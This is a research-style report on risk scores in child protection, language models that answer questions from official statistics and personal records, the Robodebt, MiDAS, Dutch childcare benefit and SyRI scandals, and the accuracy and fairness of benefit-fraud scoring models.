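When they had the score, the teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did not carry out more investigations in total or visit more of the children with high scores.

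This makes sense because the score covers the family's history but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Social workers often already know the families with high scores, and the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit might add little. The team's notes suggest that with the score they spent less effort piecing together the history and could focus more on what had changed at home. Gains were largest in complicated cases.

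Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than a rule that investigated the highest-scoring cases would have done. They had to calculate the rule's results because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone.

The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but teams using it investigated both groups at about the same rate. The sample had only 170 Black children, so the exact figures are uncertain.

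A second randomised trial had a similar overall result, although the score affected decisions differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case file. With the score, supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and the agency later received fewer reports of maltreatment. The score did not widen racial gaps. However, reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits because they depend on who is watching the child, which changes when a child enters foster care.

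Denmark has a child protection tool called Decision Support, which produces a risk score from data already in the social worker's case system. *Failing Our Youngest*, an audit whose team obtained part of the algorithm through a freedom of information request, found that the tool had never been formally evaluated. It also found that the tool gave inconsistent scores, discriminated by age and suffered from information leakage, where a model has access to clues about the answer that it would not have in real use. The team advised local governments against using such tools. *Kort projektbeskrivelse Underretninger i Fokus*, a project description from Aarhus University, describes plans for a randomised trial in four to six municipalities. In the pilot stage, social workers were to assess each case as usual before opening the score.

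## What do official records add to language models?

Unlike a risk score, which gives a caseworker one number, a language model grounded in official records can answer questions in words. Published statistics, such as census tables, help the model give correct figures. A person's own tax, health or benefits file would let it answer questions about that person. Researchers also use census totals to create imaginary people, then have the model answer surveys as those people.

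In tests, published statistics greatly improve language models, with little loss of privacy because the tables contain totals and averages. Only the personal assistant needs to open an individual's file.

### How a question becomes a database query

Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, built a test from more than 2,000 tables published by Statistics Netherlands. (SQL is the standard language for querying databases.) One question asks for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools during 2003 and 2004. An assistant answers it in five steps:

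1. A search program compares the question with the descriptions of about 1,000 English-language tables and finds one on school size by type of education and religion.
2. The model matches the words of the question to the table's codes.
3. It writes a query asking for the average of the enrolment column over the rows with those codes.
4. The database runs the query and returns 13,755.
5. The model reports the figure in a sentence.

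| Words in the question | Code in the table |
|---|---|
| Primary schools | A025280 |
| Small (fewer than 101 pupils) | A041906 |
| Roman Catholic | A041917 |
| 2003 and 2004 | 2003SJ00, 2004SJ00 |

The result is the total number of pupils at all such schools, averaged over two years. The figure is accurate, but someone who wanted to know the size of a typical small Catholic school would need a different one.

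In the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) own tool, the model likewise only writes the request, and a statistical agency's database supplies the number (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026, *StatGPT*). The IMF says that users therefore receive the exact published figure every time. That is true of whichever series the model requests, but the model can still request the wrong one. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides, lists 20 places to look for the growth and inflation figures of the G7 group of large rich economies, along with several similar measures, including gross domestic product, gross domestic income and two kinds of price index.

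### Accuracy with and without the database

Tebrake and colleagues also tested ChatGPT without their tool, asking it for the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025 as given in the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), a blog post about the paper, quotes the results. ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the question in one conversation and 17% when they started a new conversation each time. Uploading the publication didn't help, and ChatGPT was then right 14% of the time.

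Wrong figures of this kind are hard to spot. The Market Research Society, a British professional body, asked several chatbots one question about UK statistics. All the answers fell within the expected range, but few were right (*Inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools for extracting data*).

A US government pilot measured how much database access helps language models. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues used two public datasets in July and August 2025. CDC PLACES gives health estimates for small areas, and USAspending lists federal grants, contracts and loans. The researchers built a server for each dataset using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Each server gives the model a list of tools. To answer a question about dentist visits in one county, the model picks the PLACES tool and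 fills in the year, measure and type of area. The server turns these into a query and returns the result.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini, looking up PLACES figures | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini, looking up USAspending figures | 0% |
| ChatGPT, with the database's reply pasted into the question | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the PLACES server | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the USAspending server | 89.5% |

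ChatGPT could read the figures once it had them, but it had trouble finding them. When the researchers asked it to write the database query itself, only 17% of its queries were valid. Many wrong answers came from confusing the year the data were released with the year they were collected. The 2024 release of PLACES contains data collected in 2022, but a chatbot asked about 2022 usually looked in the 2022 release.

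The USAspending score slightly overstates the benefit of official records. Seven of the 19 questions were about definitions and methods, such as what counts as an award, and the chatbots had already answered that kind of question perfectly from public web pages. Claude was fully right on 17 of the 19, so it got at least 10 of the 12 questions that needed data. One of its two failures happened because part of the USAspending database was down.

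The server made some answers worse. Mendoza and colleagues asked three questions that their USAspending tools did not cover. Without the server, Claude sometimes gave no answer, but with it Claude misapplied the tools and gave wrong figures. A test with only answerable questions would miss this problem. *OGD4All* (2026), a test of assistants for Zurich's open data, has 199 questions, including 30 that the data cannot answer.

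Several organisations now offer ways to connect language models to public data. According to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*, the US Census Bureau has published a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, though it does not yet cover all the bureau's data. Google first tried building the connection into particular models. Google Research's *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons* introduced DataGemma, a set of open models from 2024 that draw on Data Commons, Google's collection of public datasets. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, announced a server for AI agents in general. Google has hosted this server since February 2026, so developers no longer have to run their own copy.

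### Choosing among a thousand tables

The US pilot gave Claude a few tools, each made for one dataset. The Dutch test is harder because the assistant first has to find the right table among more than a thousand. It also uses newer models, including GPT 6 Sol and Claude 5 Sonnet. Lageweg and colleagues scored the numbers each query returned against the expected ones, using F1:

| Model and language | Right table supplied | Software had to find the table |
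|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, English | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| GPT 6 Sol, Dutch | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet, English | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet, Dutch | 0.54 | 0.31 |

A separate search program proposed five tables for each question. The five included all the necessary tables for only 65% of the English questions and 56% of the Dutch ones, so part of the drop is due to the search program.

On a stricter measure, which requires the whole result to match, no model scored above 16% even with the right table. This measure greatly understates the models' accuracy, because in each run between 17% and 53% of the queries selected the right data and returned the right values but failed, typically because their columns differed from the expected ones. If these queries are counted as correct, the best run answered roughly six in ten questions correctly.

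Official tables are easy to misread from their column names alone. "Green energy" can include biomass in one table and exclude it in another. A municipality can become part of a larger one from one year to the next, so the statistics office publishes nearly identical regional tables for different years. The method for measuring electricity prices in the Dutch consumer price index changed in 2023. Lageweg and colleagues therefore supplied a file of definitions and units with the tables, but the models still had to use it correctly and write each query from a single prompt. An agent that could inspect the tables and try again might do better.

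Some questions need a calculation after the model looks up the data. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) found that models were substantially more accurate when they could run code on the data, and that they made large errors when working by reasoning alone.

### Figures without their footnotes

A model can retrieve the correct figures and still draw the wrong conclusion. Mendoza and colleagues asked whether Brooks County or Cameron County had the higher diabetes rate in 2022. Cameron's estimate is slightly higher, but the margins of error are too wide to separate the two counties, and the researchers' answer key reflects this. A model that retrieved both estimates and named the county with the higher one would mislead the user.

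OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that a chatbot can drop the date, the method or a note about a later revision when it passes on a figure. The paper cites a 2025 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests that a discontinued statistical series could stay in circulation in the same way.

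### Answers about one person

An assistant needs the rules and a woman's file to tell her whether she can work more hours without losing her benefit. The software looks up her file as it would a statistic, but it sends her identity number instead of a year and a county, and gets back her earnings and payments.

Some large government assistants work without access to people's records. Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers from published guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026, draws on more than 29,000 official sources. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the site provides only information for now, but that the government plans to add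 forms, applications and renewals from 2027. Users can already upload PDFs, so a person could show it a letter about their own claim without the agency giving the model access to its files. In Australia, the tax office and the benefits agency are preparing for AI agents that deal with them on a citizen's behalf (Information Age, *Can you do my tax?*, 2026).

The OECD cites a 2024 study of questions about government policy in which language models retrieved information with 90.7% accuracy from well-structured text and 85.6% from less structured text. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared models' replies to more than 22,000 computer-generated questions with the official answers on gov.uk and found some wrong advice. Its test included fairly small models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so stronger ones may do better.

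A personal assistant must also get the facts about the person right, which these tests do not measure. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every euro that a claimant earns above €400 a month. Suppose also that Maria, a claimant, earned €600 in March and €800 in April, but her file still shows the March figure. An assistant that applies the rule correctly to the file tells her that her benefit will fall by €100, when the true reduction is €200. If it has her April pay but misses the €400 allowance, it tells her the reduction is €400. She cannot check either answer against a published table, as she could a census figure.

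An assistant can give a wrong answer because it has the wrong record or because it misapplies the rule, and the two risks compound. If it has the right, current record 90% of the time and applies the rule correctly 90% of the time, only about 81% of its answers will be reliable. An agency would therefore have to test the assistant on real files, including outdated ones, as well as on questions about the rules.

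It would also have to control who can see what. Maria should reach only her own file. A job adviser may need her work history but does not need her psychiatric diagnoses. The database software can enforce these limits by taking the user's identity from the login and ignoring any request for other records. In the US pilot, the model itself filled in the year and the area, which is harmless with public data. If a model filled in identity numbers the same way, a mistake or a deliberately misleading prompt could retrieve a stranger's file.

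### Survey answers from invented people

In silicon sampling, a program draws a profile at random, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree, and asks a language model to answer a questionnaire as that person. It repeats this for thousands of profiles. Researchers use the answers to estimate public opinion, study markets and try out questionnaires before a real survey. Census tables can supply the mix of profiles. The estimated share of people who agree with a statement is then

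estimate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … 

where each w is a group's share of the population and each p is the share of that group for whom the model answers "agree". The census makes the w's accurate, but the p's come from the model, which learned them mostly from text written for other purposes.

Suppose that 40% of adults are under 45 and 60% are older, and that 70% of the younger group and 30% of the older group agree with a statement. Overall, 46% of adults agree. If a language model makes the groups too similar and estimates 60% and 50%, the overall estimate is 54%, even though the census weights are exactly right. The PLACES health estimates also use population data to weight groups, but their group rates come from a large survey of real people.

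The OECD cites research showing that simulated respondents understate the diversity of real groups and misrepresent minorities. It also cites a 2024 comparison that estimated the same statistical relationships from synthetic and real survey answers, in a case chosen to favour the synthetic ones. Coefficients measure how strongly one answer or trait goes with another, and 48% of the synthetic ones differed significantly from the real ones. A third of those pointed in the opposite direction. The models were older than today's, but a more recent paper shows why checking the totals is not enough.

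*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares whole sets of answers and points out that a synthetic population can match a real one on every single question and still contain people unlike anyone in it. For example, suppose the same half of the public supports both a new tax and a new hospital. A model that produces 50% support for each, but independently, gets both totals right. But half of its invented people support one and oppose the other, a combination that no real person holds. A politician using the synthetic data would wrongly conclude that many voters want the hospital but not the tax.

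Generating more answers from each profile does not solve the problem. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) generated 554,940 synthetic responses about cultural tastes, 60 for each of 9,249 people in a real survey. The variation among the 60 answers from one profile is the model's own, and may be quite different from the variation among 60 real people with that profile. A census profile also does not include a person's plans, and information about plans made the small Dutch survey so useful for predicting births.

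*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) replaces the demographic profile with five numbers that describe a person's psychological traits, aiming for more realistic variation. The researchers draw these numbers from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as real people's scores. They also pick each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, because always taking the most likely answer would make a group that is 60% in favour appear 100% in favour. Unlike census tables, the real scores come from individual people's questionnaire answers, so this approach again needs personal data, though from a survey rather than a government file.

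## What happened when agencies turned linked records into debts and accusations?

Welfare and tax agencies linked records to look for overpayments and fraud long before anyone connected those records to a chatbot. Courts and official inquiries have examined four of these schemes: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in the US state of Michigan, and the childcare benefits scandal and a system called SyRI in the Netherlands. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare checks left many people with debts they did not owe or penalties far larger than their mistakes warranted. A court stopped SyRI without anyone showing that it had accused the wrong person.

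### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and claimants report this themselves. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government checked their reports against income data from the tax office. Justice Beach described the method, known as income averaging, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), the ruling that approved the latest compensation. The government took a person's income over a longer period, often a year, divided it evenly among the fortnights and treated each share as that fortnight's earnings.

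Suppose Jo earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits from January to June and truthfully reports no income. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | Jo's real income per fortnight | Income after averaging | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
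| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none claimed | none claimed |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 |

Jo appears to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, which adds up to a false debt of A$5,850. The average is also wrong for the months when she worked, but she received no benefit then, so the two errors do not cancel out.

Suppose Ray has no job from July to December, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June while claiming benefits and hiding his pay. He owes A$6,500, but averaging gives him the same A$5,850 bill as Jo because it uses only their yearly totals, which are identical. The method works for people with steady pay, but many people claim benefits because their pay has stopped. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about this flaw in 2017, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken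 Robodebt debts*.

When the averaged income didn't match a person's reports, the person had to explain the difference. According to a summary of the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Some people therefore needed payslips that were years old. Anyone who didn't send enough information received a debt. The government collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

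The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, and when officials recalculated the debts without averaging, they found that some people owed at least as much as the government had already taken. The original claims were still unlawful because the government had no legal basis for claiming money based on an average alone.

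Officials knew about the legal problem from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document saying that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that no legislation was needed, left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. A tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions rejected averaging many times, but the government kept using it.

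The Australian government has refunded money it collected under Robodebt, and paid about A$112 million more under a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, which allowed claimants to argue that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement for a further A$475 million in compensation. People who had repaid unlawful debts can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. Relatives of people whose deaths Robodebt contributed to can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026. The Department of Social Services expects payments to begin before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*), and the court expects the last ones by July 2028.

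### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The recession had left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might be missing millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people had claimed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in one of the lawsuits, describes what happened when the two did not match:

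1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, either by post or through an online account that some people had stopped using. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
2. If no answer came, the system recorded that the claimant had committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant added that the mistake was unintentional.
3. It sent out notices demanding the money back with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
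4. If the debt remained unpaid, the agency took the claimant's tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Fraud legally requires intent, which MiDAS could not determine. The consulting company CSG had advised the agency to have an examiner review the computer's decisions and to warn claimants that failing to reply would count against them. The agency's new questionnaire contained no such warning, and MiDAS decided many cases by itself, usually at night.

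The system did catch real errors. Kristen Mendyk had reported the wrong wages, by mistake, she said. The agency mailed its questionnaires to her old address, made three findings of fraud and billed her $9,355 for the overpayment and $22,702 in penalties. By July 2016 it had taken almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She later settled, admitted to fraud and agreed to pay about $6,800.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman, who had done nothing wrong, that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It cancelled the debt and returned his money that September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

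The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and then reviewed the old ones. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, which cover 49,910 people:

| How the agency decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then a member of staff | 22,589 | 44% |

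Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the fraud findings. The 93% error rate often given in news reports comes from an early stage of the review, when the agency had overturned 20,965 of 22,427 decisions (Associated Press, 2017). Both percentages measure how often the accusation of fraud was wrong. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so the penalty was unjustified.

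Michigan also averaged income, before Robodebt and on a smaller scale. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported them weekly, and the agency spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that this averaging caused 72% of the first 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had handled. The US Department of Labor no longer allowed the practice, so the agency reversed these decisions unless an employer could supply weekly figures. Some of these claimants may have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, but the agency could not show it.

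The lawsuits had mixed results. A separate settlement in federal court required the state to stop collecting the automated debts and review them. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights. The ruling allowed Bauserman's case to continue but did not decide whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create a right to sue for damages. The third would have kept the test lower courts had been using, and concluded that it did not justify damages in this case. In another case in 2023, federal judges dismissed the claims against two agency supervisors, stressing that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

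The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in Bauserman's case, or at most about $6,700 each. They were about 6% of the people whose cases the agency had reviewed. Carr reports that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt because of MiDAS debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

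Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim a benefit that covers most of the cost. The tax administration pays it in advance, based on estimated income and childcare hours, and corrects the amount later. It holds parents' tax records and can look up their addresses, families and nationality in the population register. From 2013 it ran a risk model on benefit applications. The agency went wrong both in how it chose whom to check and in what it demanded from parents once it had found a fault. Accounts of the scandal often merge these two failures.

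The risk model was a self-learning system that scored each application using patterns in earlier applications that officials had found to be right or wrong. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores, but could not see why they had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. Parents had to live in the country legally to receive the benefit, but many people without Dutch nationality do. The authority also found that the tax administration had kept old records of second nationalities that it should have deleted, and fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021.

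The debts came from the benefits law as the tax administration applied it, not from the model's calculations. The country's highest administrative court upheld that approach for years. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs, and if they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, or if a document was missing, they lost the entire benefit for the year.

Suppose childcare costs a family €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of the cost. The family receives €9,000 and should pay the other €1,000 itself, but can prove it paid only €900. Its proven costs are €9,900, which would entitle it to €8,910, so a proportionate correction would be €90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family owed the full €9,000.

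The court abandoned this interpretation in October 2019, ruling that the same law allowed smaller repayments. By then many families had debts of tens of thousands of euros. The tax administration refused payment plans to parents it accused, often on little evidence, of intent or gross negligence.

Many of the families came to the agency's attention through their childminding agencies, not through the model. A special team investigated agencies it suspected of fraud, then stopped the benefits of all the parents who used them. In the best-known case, it treated about 300 families as suspects because they used a single agency in Eindhoven.

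A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges had all contributed to the injustice, and the government resigned the following month. About 68,000 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has recognised tens of thousands of them as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and those who can show greater losses receive more. The programme has cost billions of euros.

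### Why the court stopped SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch tool for finding possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. At the request of a group of public bodies, the social affairs ministry could combine 17 categories of data, including income, debts, housing, property, education, health insurance and past fines. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (Hague District Court, 2020) describes how a public foundation linked and pseudonymised the files, then compared them with a risk model. Each warning sign carried points, with more for rarer signs.

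Because the government had kept the model secret, the court could give only a few examples of possible warning signs, such as a sudden rise in someone's bank balance or the registration of several cars in a short time. If the rise were worth four points, the cars three, and the cut-off were six, a person with both signs would score seven. The foundation would then decode the file and pass it to the ministry's inspectorate, where analysts decide whether to issue a risk report. The report can stay on file for two years, and police and prosecutors can ask to see it.

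Civil society groups and a trade union sued, and won in February 2020. They did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the government accepted that linking people's files interfered with it. A government may interfere for good reasons, but the law must strike a fair balance and include safeguards against abuse. The judges therefore examined the legislation, which weak safeguards would make defective even if no official had misused it.

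They agreed with the government that fighting fraud was a good reason and that it should use new technology to do so. They also accepted that SyRI did not need to have proved its effectiveness in advance. But they found three problems with the safeguards:

- Nobody outside the government could check the risk model. The government argued that fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew the warning signs. The judges replied that secrecy also prevented them from checking how the model worked, or whether it treated poorer people and immigrants unfairly.
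- People did not know that the system had processed their data, or even that a risk report about them existed, so they could not challenge it. Officials had to announce a project in the government gazette, but did not have to tell the residents concerned.
- Each participating body decided for itself whether its own data were necessary. No independent person considered beforehand whether combining all the files was justified, although the judges found it hard to think of personal data that the list excluded.

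Analysts checked for false alarms before issuing a report, but the judges considered this insufficient because the analysts' method was also secret. Officials had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas, which the judges said was not necessarily unlawful. The judges did not need evidence of discrimination to reach their decision, because the law gave nobody a way to find out whether the model was biased.

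The ruling removed the legal basis for SyRI but left in place public bodies' general power to exchange data. The judges said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8. They refused to order the government to publish the models or destroy the data, and awarded the claimants only their legal costs of €3,250.51. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, the government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. The court did not say how many people SyRI had affected. Officials had launched five projects since 2015, and people whose data went through the system without their being flagged would have no reason to know.

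### Four kinds of failure

The causes overlap, but sorting them shows which problems better data or better models could have solved.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Childcare benefits | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Yearly income, too coarse for a fortnightly benefit | Quarterly wages; old addresses | Out-of-date records of second nationality | Unknown |
| Bad inference | Even pay assumed | Even pay assumed; silence taken as proof of fraud | Nationality taken as a sign of risk; small faults taken as grounds for full repayment | Impossible to check |
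| Reversed burden of proof | Claimants had to disprove the debt | Claimants had to disprove fraud | Parents had to prove every payment | People did not know there was anything to disprove |
| Missing human review | Computer-generated debts, with people left to correct them | Most findings by computer alone | Staff review, under a rule that left little room for judgement | Staff review, by a secret method |

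Inaccurate data did the least damage. Even accurate yearly and quarterly totals could produce false debts when agencies averaged them to estimate income for single weeks or fortnights. More detailed pay data would have removed the need for averaging, but it would not have helped Michigan tell a mistake from a lie, or saved a Dutch family from repaying €9,000 over a missing €100.

The reversed burden of proof turned poor guesses into debts. A mismatch between two files can justify asking an employer for payslips. If the Australian government had needed those payslips before it could claim the money, averaging would only have produced a list of cases to investigate, and one phone call would have settled Jo's case. But collecting evidence takes staff time, and the savings ministers expected depended on claimants doing that work. People who had moved, fallen ill or lost old papers were the least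 able to do it.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can reach a different decision. Michigan's staff used the same decision rules as the computer, and the agency later reversed 44% of the findings they helped make. That was about half the reversal rate for findings made by the computer alone, although the cases that reached staff may also have been different. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In Australia, tribunal members overturned individual debts, but the government accepted each ruling and kept using the same method for everyone else.

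All four schemes could have gone wrong similarly without machine learning. Robodebt's calculation needed only division. MiDAS followed fixed "if this, then that" rules, and the federal judge in one of the cases called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The Dutch government told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, and the judges accepted that it was not using deep learning at the time, although the law allowed it.

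Only the childcare model learned from data, and it influenced which families officials checked. Without it, the agency might have checked fewer foreign parents. But it would still have demanded full repayment from those it caught, and the team investigating childminding agencies would still have cut off whole groups of families. Discrimination might also have continued, since the data protection authority found that officials had used nationality outside the risk model when they looked for organised fraud.

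## How accurate and how fair are models that score people for benefit fraud?

Like the Dutch tax administration, other benefit agencies have used models that learn from past cases to choose whom to investigate. Auditors, academics and journalists have examined six of these models, in Rotterdam, Amsterdam, Sweden, Denmark, France and the United Kingdom. Rotterdam's model did somewhat better than picking people at random, and Amsterdam's did no better than caseworkers in its live trial. Where figures by group exist, some groups were more likely than others to be wrongly suspected.

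### How such a model is built

Rotterdam, the second-largest Dutch city, pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. It gave the trained model and its code to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, whose journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, describe how it worked:

1. The city took roughly 12,700 people it had already investigated and labelled each one as in breach of the rules or not.
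2. It attached 315 facts from its own files to each person. These included age, sex, neighbourhood, past relationships, language skills and caseworkers' comments, some of them about physical appearance.
3. It trained 500 boosted trees on these cases to give each person a risk score from 0 to 1.
4. Between 2017 and 2021, officials ranked everyone on benefits by score and investigated the people at the top, about 1,000 a year.

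Investigators then decided each case. They might ask for bank statements or visit the home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

The label in step 1 rarely means fraud. In Rotterdam, a breach could be an unreported change in someone's living situation. Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan (2018), counts any payment above what the law allows as incorrect, whoever caused it and whether or not they meant to. The most common cause, in 54% of the cases it detected, was that the claimant had given wrong information, which can happen by accident.

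The number of such errors that count as fraud depends heavily on the agency's definition. Försäkringskassan checks a random sample of claims for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child, and counts a claim as fraudulent if at least two days were wrong. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty claims are fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day rule would reduce the share to just over 6%. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and sent 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, of which 249 had ended in a conviction or plea bargain.

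### Learning only from people under suspicion

A model can learn only from people whose claims someone has checked, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Rotterdam chose some of the cases in its training data at random, but others came from anonymous tips or from investigations of a single group, such as all the young men on benefits in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample of claimants.

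If the training data overstated everyone's risk equally, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be correct. The ranking goes wrong when different groups enter the data by different routes. Suppose that men and women break the rules equally often. Tips lead to a breach 60% of the time because neighbours report what they have seen, and checks on a whole neighbourhood do so 20% of the time. If most of the women came from tips and most of the men from neighbourhood checks, the training data would look like this:

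| | From tips | From neighbourhood checks | In breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 80 | 20 | 52 |
| 100 men | 20 | 80 | 28 |

A model trained on these 200 people would rate women as nearly twice as risky as men. Adding more cases from the same sources would only make it more confident in that rating.

People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's benefit claimants but only 0.4% of the data used to train the city's fraud model, or 52 people. Age was nevertheless the most influential of the model's 315 variables, and younger people received higher scores. The city also retrained the model every year on new investigations, including those the model had prompted. If an early version wrongly treated a group as risky, investigators would find more breaches in that group because they had looked there, and later versions would learn from those breaches.

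Random checks are the best remedy because they show how often each group breaks the rules. But they also mean investigating people without grounds for suspicion. If 21% of claimants are in breach, about 79 of every 100 people checked at random will have done nothing wrong.

Even a random check depends on the person who carries it out. Amsterdam's training labels recorded whether an application had been "worthy of investigation", and the city admitted that staff interpreted this phrase in different ways. Riksrevisionen (2026), Sweden's national audit office, reports that some Försäkringskassan caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names spoke no Swedish, and wrote to them instead of phoning. These claimants could wait longer as a result. If a letter then goes unanswered or a file stays incomplete, a model could also treat that as a trait of the claimant.

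### What Rotterdam's hit rate meant

The city's own documents put the model at 50% better than random selection at finding breaches. Taking 21% as the rate for random checks, the model's precision would be about 31.5%:

| Per 1,000 investigations | Chosen at random | Chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| In breach | 210 | 315 |
| Not in breach | 790 | 685 |

The model would find 105 more breaches and spare 105 people a pointless investigation, but more than two thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. It would also miss nearly everyone in breach, since 6,300 of the 30,000 claimants (21%) would be in breach and the city investigated only about 1,000 a year on the model's advice. This calculation assumes that the 50% improvement held for ordinary claimants, who differed from the people in the training data. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a chart of the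 model's recall against its false alarms, called it "essentially random guessing".

Braun and colleagues tested which traits raised a score by making copies of the training data and giving everyone the same value for one trait. For example, they scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman, leaving everything else the same. They then changed several traits at once in the same way. A person counted as flagged if their score would have been in the top 10% of the original data.

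| Comparison, other facts held equal | How much likelier to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.25 times |
| Not passed the Dutch language requirement, compared with passed about two years ago | over 1.5 times |
| Poor Dutch on every measure, compared with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
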